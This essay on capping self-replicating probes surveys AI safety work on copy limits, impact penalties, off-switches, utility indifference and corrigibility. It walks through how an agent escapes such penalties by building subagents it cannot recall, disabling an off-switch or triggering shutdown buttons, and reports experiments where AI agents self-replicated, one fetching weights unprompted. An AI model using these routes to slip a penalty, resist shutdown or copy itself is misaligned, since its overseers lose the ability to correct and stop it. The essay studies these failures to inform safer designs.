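A reader of Armstrong's 2015 post pointed out that humans have powerful minds but still can't create subagents that follow their aims, which is the problem of building safe AI. Another replied that people would be much better at this if they could copy their brains and modify them at will. A copy is the subagent whose goals the controller can predict best, and it is the one that a copy limit counts. A new design might misread its goal, and a settler might take the payment and build nothing. The limit therefore makes delegation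 riskier, although the figures above suggest that the controller may accept a lot of risk. Some routes need hardly any trust, since a factory with a fixed program can't turn against the controller, and leaving the design files unlocked takes no effort or resources.

AI agents can already hand the copying to another agent when told to. In the hacking experiments of Air and colleagues, one agent broke into a server and then started a second agent to install the replica. With the largest open model, in the runs where the first agent didn't refuse the task, it gained full control of the server 64 percent of the time. The second agent located the model's files in 26 percent of these runs, and 19 percent ended with a working replica. In some runs an agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested it. A limit that counted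 only transfers from that machine would have missed these replicas, even though no agent was trying to evade anything.

The agents had orders to replicate and no copy limit, so the runs measured only whether they could replicate. As evidence that models may also be inclined to, Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others, in which over half of the language models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computing cluster. Those models made copies directly. Neither result shows whether a model would recruit another agent to get around a limit.

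### Blocking one route after another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, argued that answering each evasion with another ban tends to fail. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI safety reference site Arbital, explains why. If an AI's objective ranks plan X highest and its makers add a penalty that covers X, the next-best plan is often the one most similar to X that escapes the penalty, because whatever made X score well usually makes similar plans score well too.

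Suppose the controller has these plans, and each figure is the number of systems it would survey after paying for the detour:

| Plan | Score if nothing forbids it |
|---|---|
| A hundred exact copies | 100 |
| A hundred near-copies | 99 |
| A factory that builds a hundred probes | 95 |
| A subagent that builds a hundred probes | 90 |
| A settlement that builds them for pay | 70 |
| Ten copies | 10 |

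The copy limit rules out the first plan and lowers the controller's score by one point. A ban on near-copies lowers it by four more, a ban on factories by another five, and a ban on subagents by another twenty. After all four rules, the controller still scores seven times what the makers intended. They get ten copies only if they block every plan that scores above 10, including plans they haven't thought of.

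Bans could still work if there are no settlers within reach and no spare computer chips, since there may be few enough plans to ban them all. The argument also depends on the controller searching widely. One that considers only a few familiar plans may never come across the settlement. But a probe that has to deal with unknown star systems on its own needs to be good at finding unexpected solutions.

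### A controller that shares the purpose

The main reply to Yudkowsky's argument is that a well-made controller wouldn't look for gaps. He makes this point himself in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, where he argues that if a computation starts looking for ways to outwit its makers, their design has already failed. The makers' objective is somewhat like a toaster with a tiny refrigerator added to cool the toast, since S rewards every extra machine and the penalty is meant to cancel part of that reward.

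Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives two acceptable arrangements. Either the AI's aims are good enough in some area that its makers don't mind if its search succeeds, or it shouldn't be searching in that area. For the probe, the first would mean a controller whose goal reflects the purpose of the limit. If its score falls whenever the population grows too large, no matter who builds the machines, then the factory, the subagent and the paid settlement all lower its score, and it gains nothing by finding another route. The second would mean a controller that never searches for ways to get machines built outside the procedure its makers approved.

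The reply works only if the controller pursues the purpose, because it earns no points under the makers' formula for just understanding it. The makers have to put the purpose into the objective, through a formula or training, and either can go slightly wrong. They may also have several purposes, such as saving raw materials and keeping the machines from getting out of control. Ten enormous probes could satisfy one and defeat the other.

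Indifference to the limit is not enough either once the controller builds other agents. According to Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, an AI that doesn't care about a safety measure in its code would tend to leave it out when it rewrites itself or builds subagents. A controller can keep to its own limit for thousands of years and still build machines without one, because its goal gives it no reason to include one.

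## How subagents defeat impact penalties

A copy limit forbids one kind of change to the world. An *impact penalty* is meant to limit change in general, by lowering an AI's score when it changes the world, or its own power over the world, more than its task requires. A probe with a good impact penalty might not need a copy limit, since filling the Galaxy with machines is a huge change whether or not they count as copies. But in 2020 Armstrong showed that an agent can escape several of the best-known penalties by building a subagent.

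### A penalty for side effects

Suppose a robot has to cross a room as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If its designers didn't think of the vase, the robot's reward gives it no reason to walk around it. They could add a rule about vases, but they can't list everything a robot might break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, look for a penalty that works without such a list. At each step their agent receives

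r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the agent's action and r is its reward for the task. The *baseline* s′ₜ₊₁ is an imagined state, d measures how far the real state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty's weight allows large changes when the task requires them. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. Walking into a vase saves only a little time, so the penalty outweighs the benefit. A hard constraint against irreversible changes would rule out the omelette too.

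*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, illustrates the aim of impact penalties with a task from Yudkowsky. An AI has to put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, and do nothing else. An impact penalty would keep the AI from doing anything else, without its designers having to teach it everything that people value. Naiff and Goel think designing such a penalty may be easier than teaching those values, because people who disagree about whether a change is good may still agree that it is large.

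### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in *grid worlds*, small environments where the agent moves one square at a time. In one of them, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalized relative to the starting state takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

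The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The person also eats the sushi in that world, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a different problem. In another grid world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps being penalized for it. The agent therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*.

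The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by breaking it later. On its own, this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it breaks in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues address this with *rollouts*, which predict what will happen if the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and compare that with what will happen if it does nothing from the start.

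Doing nothing isn't always harmless. An AI driving a car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. The penalty then compares every action with a crash, so the AI isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats.

### Reachability and attainable utility

The designers also have to choose d. An obvious measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline, but any irreversible act then gets the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which takes every possible state into account:

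d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state s in S. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent can always get there and 0 if it never can, and the designers can make it smaller for longer routes. The measure is the average loss of reachability, with gains counted as zero.

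For example, a room with three vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states. An agent that can break vases but not mend them can reach all eight from the start. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 7/8.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals:

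PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Q_Rᵢ(s, a) − Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

- s is the current state, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- R is the reward for the agent's actual task.
- R₁, R₂ and so on are *auxiliary* rewards, which stand for other goals. The agent doesn't pursue them and only estimates how well it could.
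- Q_Rᵢ(s, a) is the total reward of type Rᵢ that the agent could expect if it took action a now and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. Later rewards count for less.
- λ is the weight of the penalty, as in the makers' copy limit.
- R_AUP is the reward that the agent ends up maximising.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals. If it does nothing, it could get 4 for the first and 6 for the second. If it takes a certain action, it could get 3 and 8. The penalty is 1 + 2 = 3, and the scale is 4 + 6 = 10. With λ = 0.67, the default in the paper, the agent loses 0.67 × 3/10, or about 0.2 points.

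Turner and his co-authors chose the auxiliary rewards at random, so the rewards contained no information about what the designers wanted. Five of them were enough to prevent side effects in their tests. Their explanation is that an agent's ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to pursue others. A robot that spills paint in a factory makes many tasks harder, probably including the one its designers should have given it.

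### Gains, losses and the off-switch

Relative reachability penalizes only losses of ability, while attainable utility preservation also penalizes gains. Gains matter more for a probe, because a controller with a million probes could do better at almost any goal. A penalty on gains would therefore restrain it without an explicit limit on copies.

Turner and colleagues had a different reason for penalizing gains, which they tested with an off-switch. In one grid world, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Shutdown would remove all its abilities, so disabling the switch counts as a gain compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone allows it. Relative reachability failed the test for this reason, as did a version of attainable utility preservation that ignored gains. The full version left the switch alone as long as it used rollouts. Without rollouts,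 the penalty compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later, and the difference is small. If survival is the only auxiliary goal and the discount factor is 0.996 per step, the unscaled penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown gives 250.

### The blue button and the red button

Armstrong's grid world contains a robot called A and three loose parts that A can assemble into a second robot, the subagent. The blue button in the east gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on it. Each turn of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Armstrong doesn't specify γ, so the figures below use 0.95.

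The designers define the penalty with a red button. A's task doesn't involve the button, but the single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 the first time a robot steps on it. A starts eight turns away, so going straight there would earn it γ⁸, or 0.66. This value measures its ability to achieve the auxiliary goal. Nothing moves unless A does, so the imagined world in the inaction baseline never changes and the comparison value stays at 0.66.

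Suppose first that the penalty covers only gains in ability. A is penalized whenever it is fewer than eight turns from the red button, because its ability then exceeds 0.66. One turn away, its ability is 0.95, so the excess is 0.29. The direct route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so if the penalty is heavy enough, A takes a winding corridor instead. The corridor takes 28 turns and yields γ²⁸, or 0.24.

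A subagent can take the direct route to the blue button in nine turns. If A spends five turns building it, the reward arrives after fourteen turns, discounted by γ¹⁴ = 0.49. A gains by building the subagent whenever that takes fewer than 19 turns, provided the building itself incurs no penalty.

The subagent passes right beside the red button. It could step on the button in one turn, so its own ability is 0.95. The penalty is zero because it uses only A's ability, which is 0.66 because A is still eight turns away.

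This depends on A having given up control of the subagent. If A could tell it to step onto the red button, A could get the button pressed in one turn, and A's ability would be 0.95. A penalty on gains therefore favours a subagent that its builder can't command, whereas the makers of a probe would choose one they could.

Adding the subagent's ability to the penalty is harder than it looks. The designers would first have to define a subagent, which raises all the difficulties Armstrong had described five years earlier. They would also have to say what the subagent *could* do. Armstrong illustrates this second problem by replacing the subagent with a boulder rolling down the corridor. It makes little sense to ask how soon the boulder could reach the red button if it tried, yet the subagent's program determines its path as firmly as momentum determines the boulder's.

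### Why doing nothing is free

The stepwise baseline fails more completely. It compares A's action with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero whenever A does nothing. Once the subagent exists, A can do nothing forever, and the penalty stays at zero whatever the subagent does.

Only building the subagent can incur a penalty, and in Armstrong's grid world it incurs none, because A's quickest way to the red button is always to walk there, whether or not it is in the middle of building. Armstrong argues more generally that the penalty depends on what A could achieve if it pursued the auxiliary goal, which A never does. A can therefore choose a subagent that would leave A's ability unchanged if A pursued that goal, but that acts freely because A doesn't.

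Rollouts make the penalty harder for a subagent to defeat if their predictions assume that A does nothing. The predictions then match what A really does, so the subagent can't treat the hypothetical and real cases differently. Armstrong says this comparison in effect becomes the inaction baseline from the moment the subagent exists. The subagent then faces some restrictions, and how much they matter depends on whether the penalty covers gains or losses.

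### Gaining ability and losing it

A penalty on losing ability still works under the inaction baseline when there is a subagent. Armstrong shows this with a second grid world, in which A starts 15 turns from the red button, with an ability of γ¹⁵, or 0.46. The loose parts no longer include legs, so a subagent can walk only if A gives up its own. A would then be unable to reach the button, so its ability would drop to zero and it would receive a penalty of 0.46. If the subagent went to the red button for A, the button would give its reward only once, and A's ability would be zero from then on.

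A can avoid the penalty by building a subagent that obeys A's orders. As long as A could order the subagent onto the red button in time, A's ability is intact, and the subagent can walk past that button to the blue one. But then the penalty has achieved its purpose, since A and the subagent together can still do what A could do before.

For the general proof, let x be A's ability to achieve the auxiliary goal minus the baseline, and let y be the same difference for A and the subagent acting together. The pair does at least as well when both pursue the auxiliary goal as when A pursues it and the subagent follows its program, so y is never less than x.

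- A penalty on losses is max(0, −x). Because y ≥ x, the pair's penalty max(0, −y) can't exceed A's, so whatever keeps A's penalty low also keeps the pair's low.
- A penalty on gains is max(0, x). Here the pair's penalty is at least as large as A's. A's can be zero while the pair's has no limit except the largest reward available.

A penalty on gains still restricts what A and the subagent actually achieve on the auxiliary goal. That can't exceed the best that A could have achieved, because A's real behaviour is one of the options that the measure considers. Suppose the direct route runs over the red button. As the subagent approaches, A's best way to get the button pressed is to wait, and its ability rises towards 1. A then incurs a large penalty, so the subagent has to go round. The penalty no longer stops A from becoming able to press the button sooner, but it still stops the button from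 actually being pressed sooner.

The difference matters whenever an agent can do something that doesn't show in the final result. Armstrong changes the red button so that it gives a reward only if a robot stays on it for an odd number of turns. The subagent can cross the button by pausing on it for one extra turn, which makes the number even. A can't do the same, because the measure assumes A would try to collect the reward, which is easy from the button.

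Armstrong tabulated the results for each kind of penalty. One row covers measures of the state of the world, which ignore what each agent could do. Naiff and Goel describe one such measure, which Armstrong had earlier proposed with Benjamin Levinstein. It tracks billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and compares them with what they would have been without the AI.

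| What the penalty measures | Baseline: doing nothing for one step | Baseline: doing nothing throughout |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | A subagent escapes it | It holds |
| Loss of the agent's ability | A subagent escapes it | It holds |
| Gain in the agent's ability | A subagent escapes it | A subagent mostly escapes it |

Attainable utility preservation penalizes both losses and gains in attainable utility, so only half of the penalty still works when the agent has a subagent. Armstrong compares this to a person who must carry little cash but always be able to get more. He can meet both requirements by spending his cash and carrying a bank card.

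He also thought the results were the wrong way round for safety, since attainable utility preservation was meant to stop an agent from gaining power. The off-switch test makes this worse, because a penalty only on losses still works against subagents but gives an agent no reason to leave its off-switch alone. Adding a penalty on gains protects the switch, but subagents undermine that added penalty.

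Naiff and Goel add that a penalty on losses is also weakened indirectly. If nothing prevents an agent from gaining power, it can become powerful enough to take drastic actions without losing any of its old abilities. For instance, it may be able to restore a forest it has cut down, so the penalty for cutting it down is small.

The proof doesn't show how easily a real AI could do this. With thousands of auxiliary goals, the subagent would have to keep A's measured ability steady on all of them. Armstrong answers that the subagent is itself intelligent and can satisfy many conditions at once. The penalty also doesn't have to reach zero. Almost any useful act incurs some penalty, so the subagent only has to incur a smaller one than the alternatives. For attainable utility preservation, he judges such a subagent "probably" possible for a capable agent, but nobody has proved that a capable agent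 will always succeed.

### Agents that tie their own hands

Subagents are one instance of a broader problem. An agent can lower a penalty on what it could do in future by removing some of its own options. In the original grid world, if A could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could take the direct route without any subagent. It would pass the red button unable to step aside and press it, so its measured ability would not rise.

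There is no definition of a subagent to rely on here. Armstrong used subagents mainly because they allow very fine control over what the first agent, A, can and can't do. In his extreme case, a new machine encloses A and promises to obey it in circumstances that will never occur. The new machine is practically A with fewer restrictions.

### Turner's reply

Turner had seen a similar weakness in his own method. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival. An agent could build a machine that holds its chances of survival at their original level whenever it tries to improve them, and otherwise leaves it free. It could then become far better at its real task while its measured ability to survive stays the same. In 2020 he proposed a new penalty, in five steps:

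1. Use the agent's own reward R as the auxiliary reward. An agent gains power in order to do better at R, so the penalty should fall on becoming better at R. The two can't come apart, because they are the same thing. A subagent that kept this penalty at zero would also have to keep A from getting better at its own task.
2. Ignore the reward that the agent collects immediately. Otherwise the penalty would punish it for doing its job and not only for gaining power.
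3. Divide by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. Turner thinks that going from 90 to 99 percent of the best possible result probably takes far more power than going from 50 to 90 percent, although the numerical change is smaller. The new divisor keeps the penalty from fading as the agent becomes more capable.
4. Stop penalising losses. An agent that uses up a one-off opportunity, or chooses a milder plan than it could, should not pay for it.
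5. Choose almost any action as the standard for inaction. Turner thought that even a random action would do, unless it systematically helped the agent.

The resulting penalty is

λ · max(V(a) − V(∅), 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

V_R(s) is the most reward of type R that the agent can expect from state s onwards. V(a) is the value it expects V_R to have one step later if it takes action a, and V(∅) is the same after doing nothing. The denominator is how much of this reward the agent expects to lose by doing nothing for one step. If that loss is zero, doing nothing is already the best plan, so the agent does nothing.

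Turner tried the new penalty on the off-switch grid world. Under the original penalty, without rollouts, the agent disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less. Reaching the goal ends the level and removes every auxiliary ability, so the agent received a reward of 1 and a penalty of about λ. With the new penalty, it disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, because it was now penalized at each step on the way to the goal. If the penalty were λ on each of eight steps, for example, the total would equal the reward of 1 at λ = 0.125.

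A lower threshold is better because Turner would have the designers start with a very high λ, at which the agent does nothing useful, and lower it until the agent's plans become helpful. This is safe if the penalty for catastrophic plans is, say, ten times the penalty for the most disruptive plan the designers would accept. Naiff and Goel doubt that the change from useless to useful will always be so gradual. The agent may also foresee long-term effects that the designers don't, so the designers could pass the safe range without noticing.

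### The objection that remained

The new penalty still compares each action with doing nothing, so it is zero whenever the agent does nothing. A commenter called Ofer saw this problem first, and Armstrong also pointed it out. Once A has built a subagent that pursues R, A can stop acting and incur no further penalty while the subagent collects as much R as it can.

Building the subagent should incur a penalty, since it makes a high score on R far more likely. But the penalty measures only the difference between continuing the work and pausing for one turn. Armstrong showed that A can arrange the project so that a pause at any stage does not worsen the expected result. Each comparison then shows no difference, so the whole gain goes unpenalised.

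Turner accepted that the objection had survived all his other repairs, and he took this as some evidence of a harder problem, though not strong evidence. He wrote that critics had declared attainable utility preservation a failure many times, and each time the fault had been a design choice that somebody could fix. Since he had just removed the auxiliary goals, he expected the next weak point to be exactly how inaction was measured. When Armstrong restated the problem as an agent's freedom to restrict its own future actions, Turner basically agreed and wondered whether some design would remove the incentive.

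Other researchers objected to Turner's new penalty. Krakovna gave the example of an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. The penalty allows the AI to let a virus escape and cause a pandemic, because the accident doesn't make it any better at designing viruses. Yet the penalty applies if the AI reads biology textbooks. She also noted that Turner's earlier results with random goals did not carry over to the new version, which had been tested only once, on a small scale.

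Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that "pursue R without becoming more able to pursue R" has a clear meaning. Turner answered with the example of a factory manager whose boss wants many paperclips this month but will fire him if he increases production capacity. Shah asked whether the manager may repair broken machines, buy another factory, make the staff work longer hours or switch to better steel. The same questions arise whenever a probe that is forbidden to increase its capacity to copy itself replaces a worn tool. Turner later conceded that his equations worked less well than he had hoped, though he still thought the idea behind them was sound.

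He has also come to reject an assumption made throughout the exchange, that an agent's goal is the reward function it was trained on. He now thinks that rewards shape an AI's behaviour during training, but that the AI may end up pursuing something else. If so, an AI trained with an impact penalty might never look for the gap that Armstrong found, or it might not care about impact at all. The argument about subagents applies most directly to an agent that actually maximises its formula, like the probe's controller.

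### Work since then

Researchers have kept using the older method. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* extended it from tiny grids to large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton. With only one random auxiliary reward, the agent finished its task while avoiding many side effects. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a version of the method as one of several ranked parts of an AI's objective.

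*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that the system adjusts as it runs, which gives formal guarantees about how often the agent breaks its limits. This addresses Naiff and Goel's worry about setting λ by hand. Adjusting λ can't help against a subagent that leaves the measured change at zero, since zero times any λ is zero. The method also allows other measures in place of Q, so whether a subagent escapes the penalty would depend on the measure the designers choose.

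Penalties on outcomes have had some success with language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies AI agents that do each other favours, some of which risk harming a team that isn't present. A penalty for harming the absent team cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents became less helpful, granting 70.5 percent of the favours instead of 77.5 percent. The penalty depended on the harm rather than on anyone's abilities, so it avoids the problem with gains. But about a quarter of the risky favours did harm even though the experimenters knew exactly which harm to look for.

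### What this means for a copy limit

The makers of a probe could cap its ability to copy itself with a rule such as "never be able to make more than ten copies". No useful probe could obey this rule literally, because a universal constructor next to a metal-rich asteroid is always able to make an eleventh copy. The makers would instead have to compare the controller's ability with a baseline and penalise gains, and a subagent undermines that kind of penalty.

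The controller could build a subagent that has its own constructor and let it go. The subagent could then make copies without limit, and the controller's own capacity would not change. The controller could also start a factory and then destroy its own constructor, leaving itself unable to make a single copy. The rule gives the controller a reason to build helpers it can't call back, because a helper it could order to make copies would count towards its own ability. The makers might end up with more probes than if they had set no limit, and with nobody able to stop the probes.

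Alternatively, they could cap the result: "never bring about more than ten copies". This is a penalty on the state of the world, and under the inaction baseline a subagent doesn't help, because the count includes every copy that would not exist if the controller had done nothing. The choice of baseline matters here as much as it does for vases:

| Copies count against the controller if they exceed | What the controller gains from |
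|---|---|
| The number at launch | Sabotaging other people's probes, as with the sushi |
| The number if it had done nothing for the latest step | Starting a factory and then doing nothing |
| The number if it had never done anything | Dismantling extra copies after they finish their surveys, as with the vase |

Dismantling copies is a problem only if the makers care about the total number ever built. If they want at most ten at once, they would want any extras dismantled. Naiff and Goel make a similar point about a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it again on the way out.

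Armstrong's result suggests that the makers could also penalise the controller for losing the ability to dismantle every machine that exists because of it, since a penalty on losing ability still works when an agent builds subagents. A subagent that would refuse to stop reduces that ability, so the controller would have to keep its helpers obedient. This rule doesn't cap the number of machines, because the controller could have a billion obedient probes and never dismantle them. Reaching probes across the Galaxy would also take thousands of years.

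The cap on results still has whatever gaps its definitions of "copy" and "bring about" leave. A subagent doesn't widen these gaps. It can exploit them, but so can the controller acting alone.

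## Requiring every descendant to carry the limit

If builders divide an allowance of ten among the machines they build, the total is limited to ten only if every new machine stays within its share. Nothing stops a helper machine without a limit from building more probes. The makers could prevent this by adding a clause to the rule, "and build nothing that does not itself obey this rule". Because the clause is part of the rule, every machine that obeys the rule must also pass the clause on, so no chain of obedient builders can produce a machine without the limit.

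The clause passes on the limit's faults along with the limit. If the limit is two copies "of yourself", the population still doubles each generation even though every machine obeys. Machines in a production cycle also obey, because they never copy themselves. The clause is therefore worth adding only to a limit that already bounds the whole population, such as a divided allowance that counts every machine able to build others.

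### The fourth condition

AI safety researchers met the same problem with off-switches. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. Such an AI should at least tolerate these attempts, not deceive or manipulate its makers, repair broken safety measures or report the damage, and preserve its makers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems or rewrites itself. The last condition means that it may create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

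For the special case of a shutdown button, they turn this into five requirements on the AI's goal:

1. The AI shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to cause the press.
4. It has a reason to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

Soares and colleagues found no goal that meets all five requirements. They also rejected penalizing the AI for building agents without shutdown buttons, because it would then search for agents that the penalty's wording doesn't cover.

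### Why an indifferent controller drops the limit

Their most developed attempt was *utility indifference*, a technique from Armstrong. It gives the AI a normal score if no shutdown command comes and a shutdown score if one does, and adjusts the shutdown score so that the AI neither seeks nor avoids the command.

Suppose a controller is about to build 100 surveyors and can fit them with receivers that stop them on command. The receivers would use up the material for one surveyor, so the fleet would survey 99 systems instead of 100. There is a one in ten chance of a command, after which the score is 0 if the fleet stops and −1,000 if it carries on.

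| Plan | No command | Command | Expected score | Score with utility indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit receivers | 99 | 0 | 89.1 | 99 |
| Leave them out | 100 | −1,000 | −10 | 100 |

Without any adjustment, the controller installs the receivers. But it could also raise its score from 89.1 to 99 by persuading the makers not to send a command. If the makers gave stopping a score above 99, the controller could instead raise its score by provoking a command.

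Utility indifference removes both incentives by adding a compensation f to the shutdown score:

f(a) = E[normal score | no command; a] − E[shutdown score | command; a]

Here a is the plan that the controller chooses beforehand, and E is the expected value. For the fleet with receivers, f is 99 − 0 = 99. For the fleet without them, f is 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, which raises the score after a command from −1,000 to 100. The controller now scores the same whether or not a command comes, so it gains nothing by influencing the makers. But the compensation also cancels the whole loss from a fleet that can't stop, so the controller leaves the receivers out and scores 100 instead of 99.

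Soares and colleagues prove this in general. In their example, an AI writes the software for the heavy machinery on a building site, and it won't accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machinery obey a shutdown command. Increasing the penalty for disobedient machinery doesn't help, because it only leads to a larger compensating reward.

The same design has a second fault. The AI plans as if no command will come, so it can gain by ensuring a command comes whenever things go badly. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails has a value of 10, because the button then goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads.

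Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists preserving shutdown behaviour in subagents and successors as an explicit goal, and the simple mixture of two scores gives the AI a reason to do this. The correction removes that reason, but a later variant, *causal indifference*, restores it. Jessica Taylor proposed the variant in 2016, and *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes it. This variant scores each plan as if somebody outside had set the command, whatever the AI does to influence it. If the chance of the command is fixed at one in ten, the controller again compares 89.1 with −10 and fits the receivers, and persuading the makers doesn't change the chance it uses. Carey and Everitt point out that such an AI still has no reason to keep the humans properly informed.

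They also count a shutdown as complete only when the AI and any subagents have stopped, so an AI that switches itself off and leaves a helper running has disobeyed. A copy limit needs a similar rule, because C leaves out the machines that a helper builds.

### A rule for spawned agents

Nayebi puts the fourth condition into a formal model. In each round of a game, an AI assistant acts immediately, asks a human for approval, or switches itself off. Its objective is a weighted sum of five parts, with the safety parts weighted to outrank the task: asking first, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact (a version of attainable utility preservation), and doing the task.

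For one round, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 would be enough if the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the impact penalty is all or nothing. Asking scores +1 on the first part and acting without approval scores −1, so acting scores 14 points lower than asking on that part. Acting could gain at most 8 points on truth, 3 on impact and 2 on the task, a total of 13, so the best plan is always to ask.

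In the version with many rounds, the assistant can spawn a new agent from given source code, weights or a prompt. The state of the world includes a list of all active subagents. Nayebi calls an assistant corrigible if it meets three conditions in every round and otherwise pursues its task. It must shut down on request. It must not interfere with the switch or erode human control more than doing nothing would. Every agent it spawns must meet all three conditions in all future rounds. Because the third condition includes itself, as the makers' clause does, it applies to every generation.

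Nayebi's Theorem 3 allows for imperfect learning and planning. It limits the chance that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step during T rounds:

Pr(failure) ≤ ε · K · (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ^−(T−1))

- ε combines the errors in the learned objective with those in the assistant's planning.
- K depends on the weights and gets smaller as the gaps between them widen.
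- γ is again the discount factor, this time applied to each round.

The sum in brackets grows very fast. At γ = 0.3 it is about 73,000 for ten rounds and about 12 billion for twenty, so the errors must be tiny for the bound to be useful. A larger γ would slow this growth, but the proof in Nayebi's extended version works only for γ below one third at best, unless the designers cap the rewards. An assistant with such a low γ gives very little weight to anything several rounds ahead.

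The theorem has two further parts. One measures human control on a scale from 0 (full control) to 1 (none). If no failure occurs in T rounds, the chance of passing a level x on this scale is at most exp(−x²/2T). For x = 0.9 and ten rounds, this bound is 0.96, which rules out almost nothing. The other part concerns whether the human gains compared with an immediate shutdown, but it requires every safe round to bring the largest benefit the model allows, which real tasks won't do.

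For a copy limit, the more serious gap is that Theorem 3 assumes spawned agents receive the five parts, because Nayebi defines the spawn action that way. The bound also covers only the first assistant's failures, although each descendant can have its own errors. If a thousand machines each have an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 percent, and one machine that loses its limit is enough to start unlimited copying.

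Nayebi calls the framework implementable in the extended version of the paper. But in the 2026 workshop version, Nayebi offers it as a guide to what developers should estimate and says it is not a ready solution for current language models.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) takes a different approach to the same condition. Hudson's AI can freely refuse any correction. The reward for each action is what the action would be worth if the AI refused corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The AI therefore has no reason to sabotage the off-switch, and the bonus gives it a small reason to accept corrections. To cover descendants, Hudson lets an AI refuse corrections on behalf of every agent that it or its offspring create, so correcting an agent requires the consent of all its predecessors. Hudson also penalizes creating agents without these properties, heavily enough to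 outweigh any gain.

Requiring the consent of all predecessors would be awkward for probes, since one ancestor that didn't respond could block a correction. The penalty assumes the designers have a list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson warns that an AI would give up points to avoid the list "on a technicality", and would give up more the more useful the forbidden agents are. In the makers' example, a subagent without a limit brings the score to 100 and obedience brings 10, so the AI benefits from any technicality that loses it fewer than 90 points. Hudson tested the method for shutdown and for changes of goal in two small grid worlds, but the extension to descendants remains theoretical.

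### What counts as a spawn for a probe

Starting a new process on a computer is a single event, and the software that starts it can copy the limit to the new process. A probe has no single command for building another machine. It melts ore, moves an arm, tightens bolts and writes a program into memory, and at some point a new machine begins to work. In Nayebi's list of possible actions, these steps resemble the ordinary commands "move" and "write". If the controller never uses the spawn command, the condition on spawned agents never applies.

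The other safeguards still apply. Nayebi's assistant asks before every action, but the human would have to work out that a long list of arm movements would build a new probe. The impact penalty might catch this, but Nayebi lists robotic control among the areas where the penalty still needs work.

The makers could instead define a spawn by its result, as any machine that starts working because of what the controller did. The rule would then cover excavators and welding tools, most of which can't store a limit. A sensible clause would therefore require new machines to comply with the limit rather than carry it. An excavator complies because it can't build other machines, but a machine that can build others complies only if something in it enforces the limit.

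This also works for factories if the clause covers what they produce. A factory with a fixed program has no goal, so the controller can't write the limit into one. The factory complies if its program puts the limit in every builder it makes and deducts that builder from the allowance. If the clause covered only agents, the controller could install a non-agent factory that makes probes with no limit.

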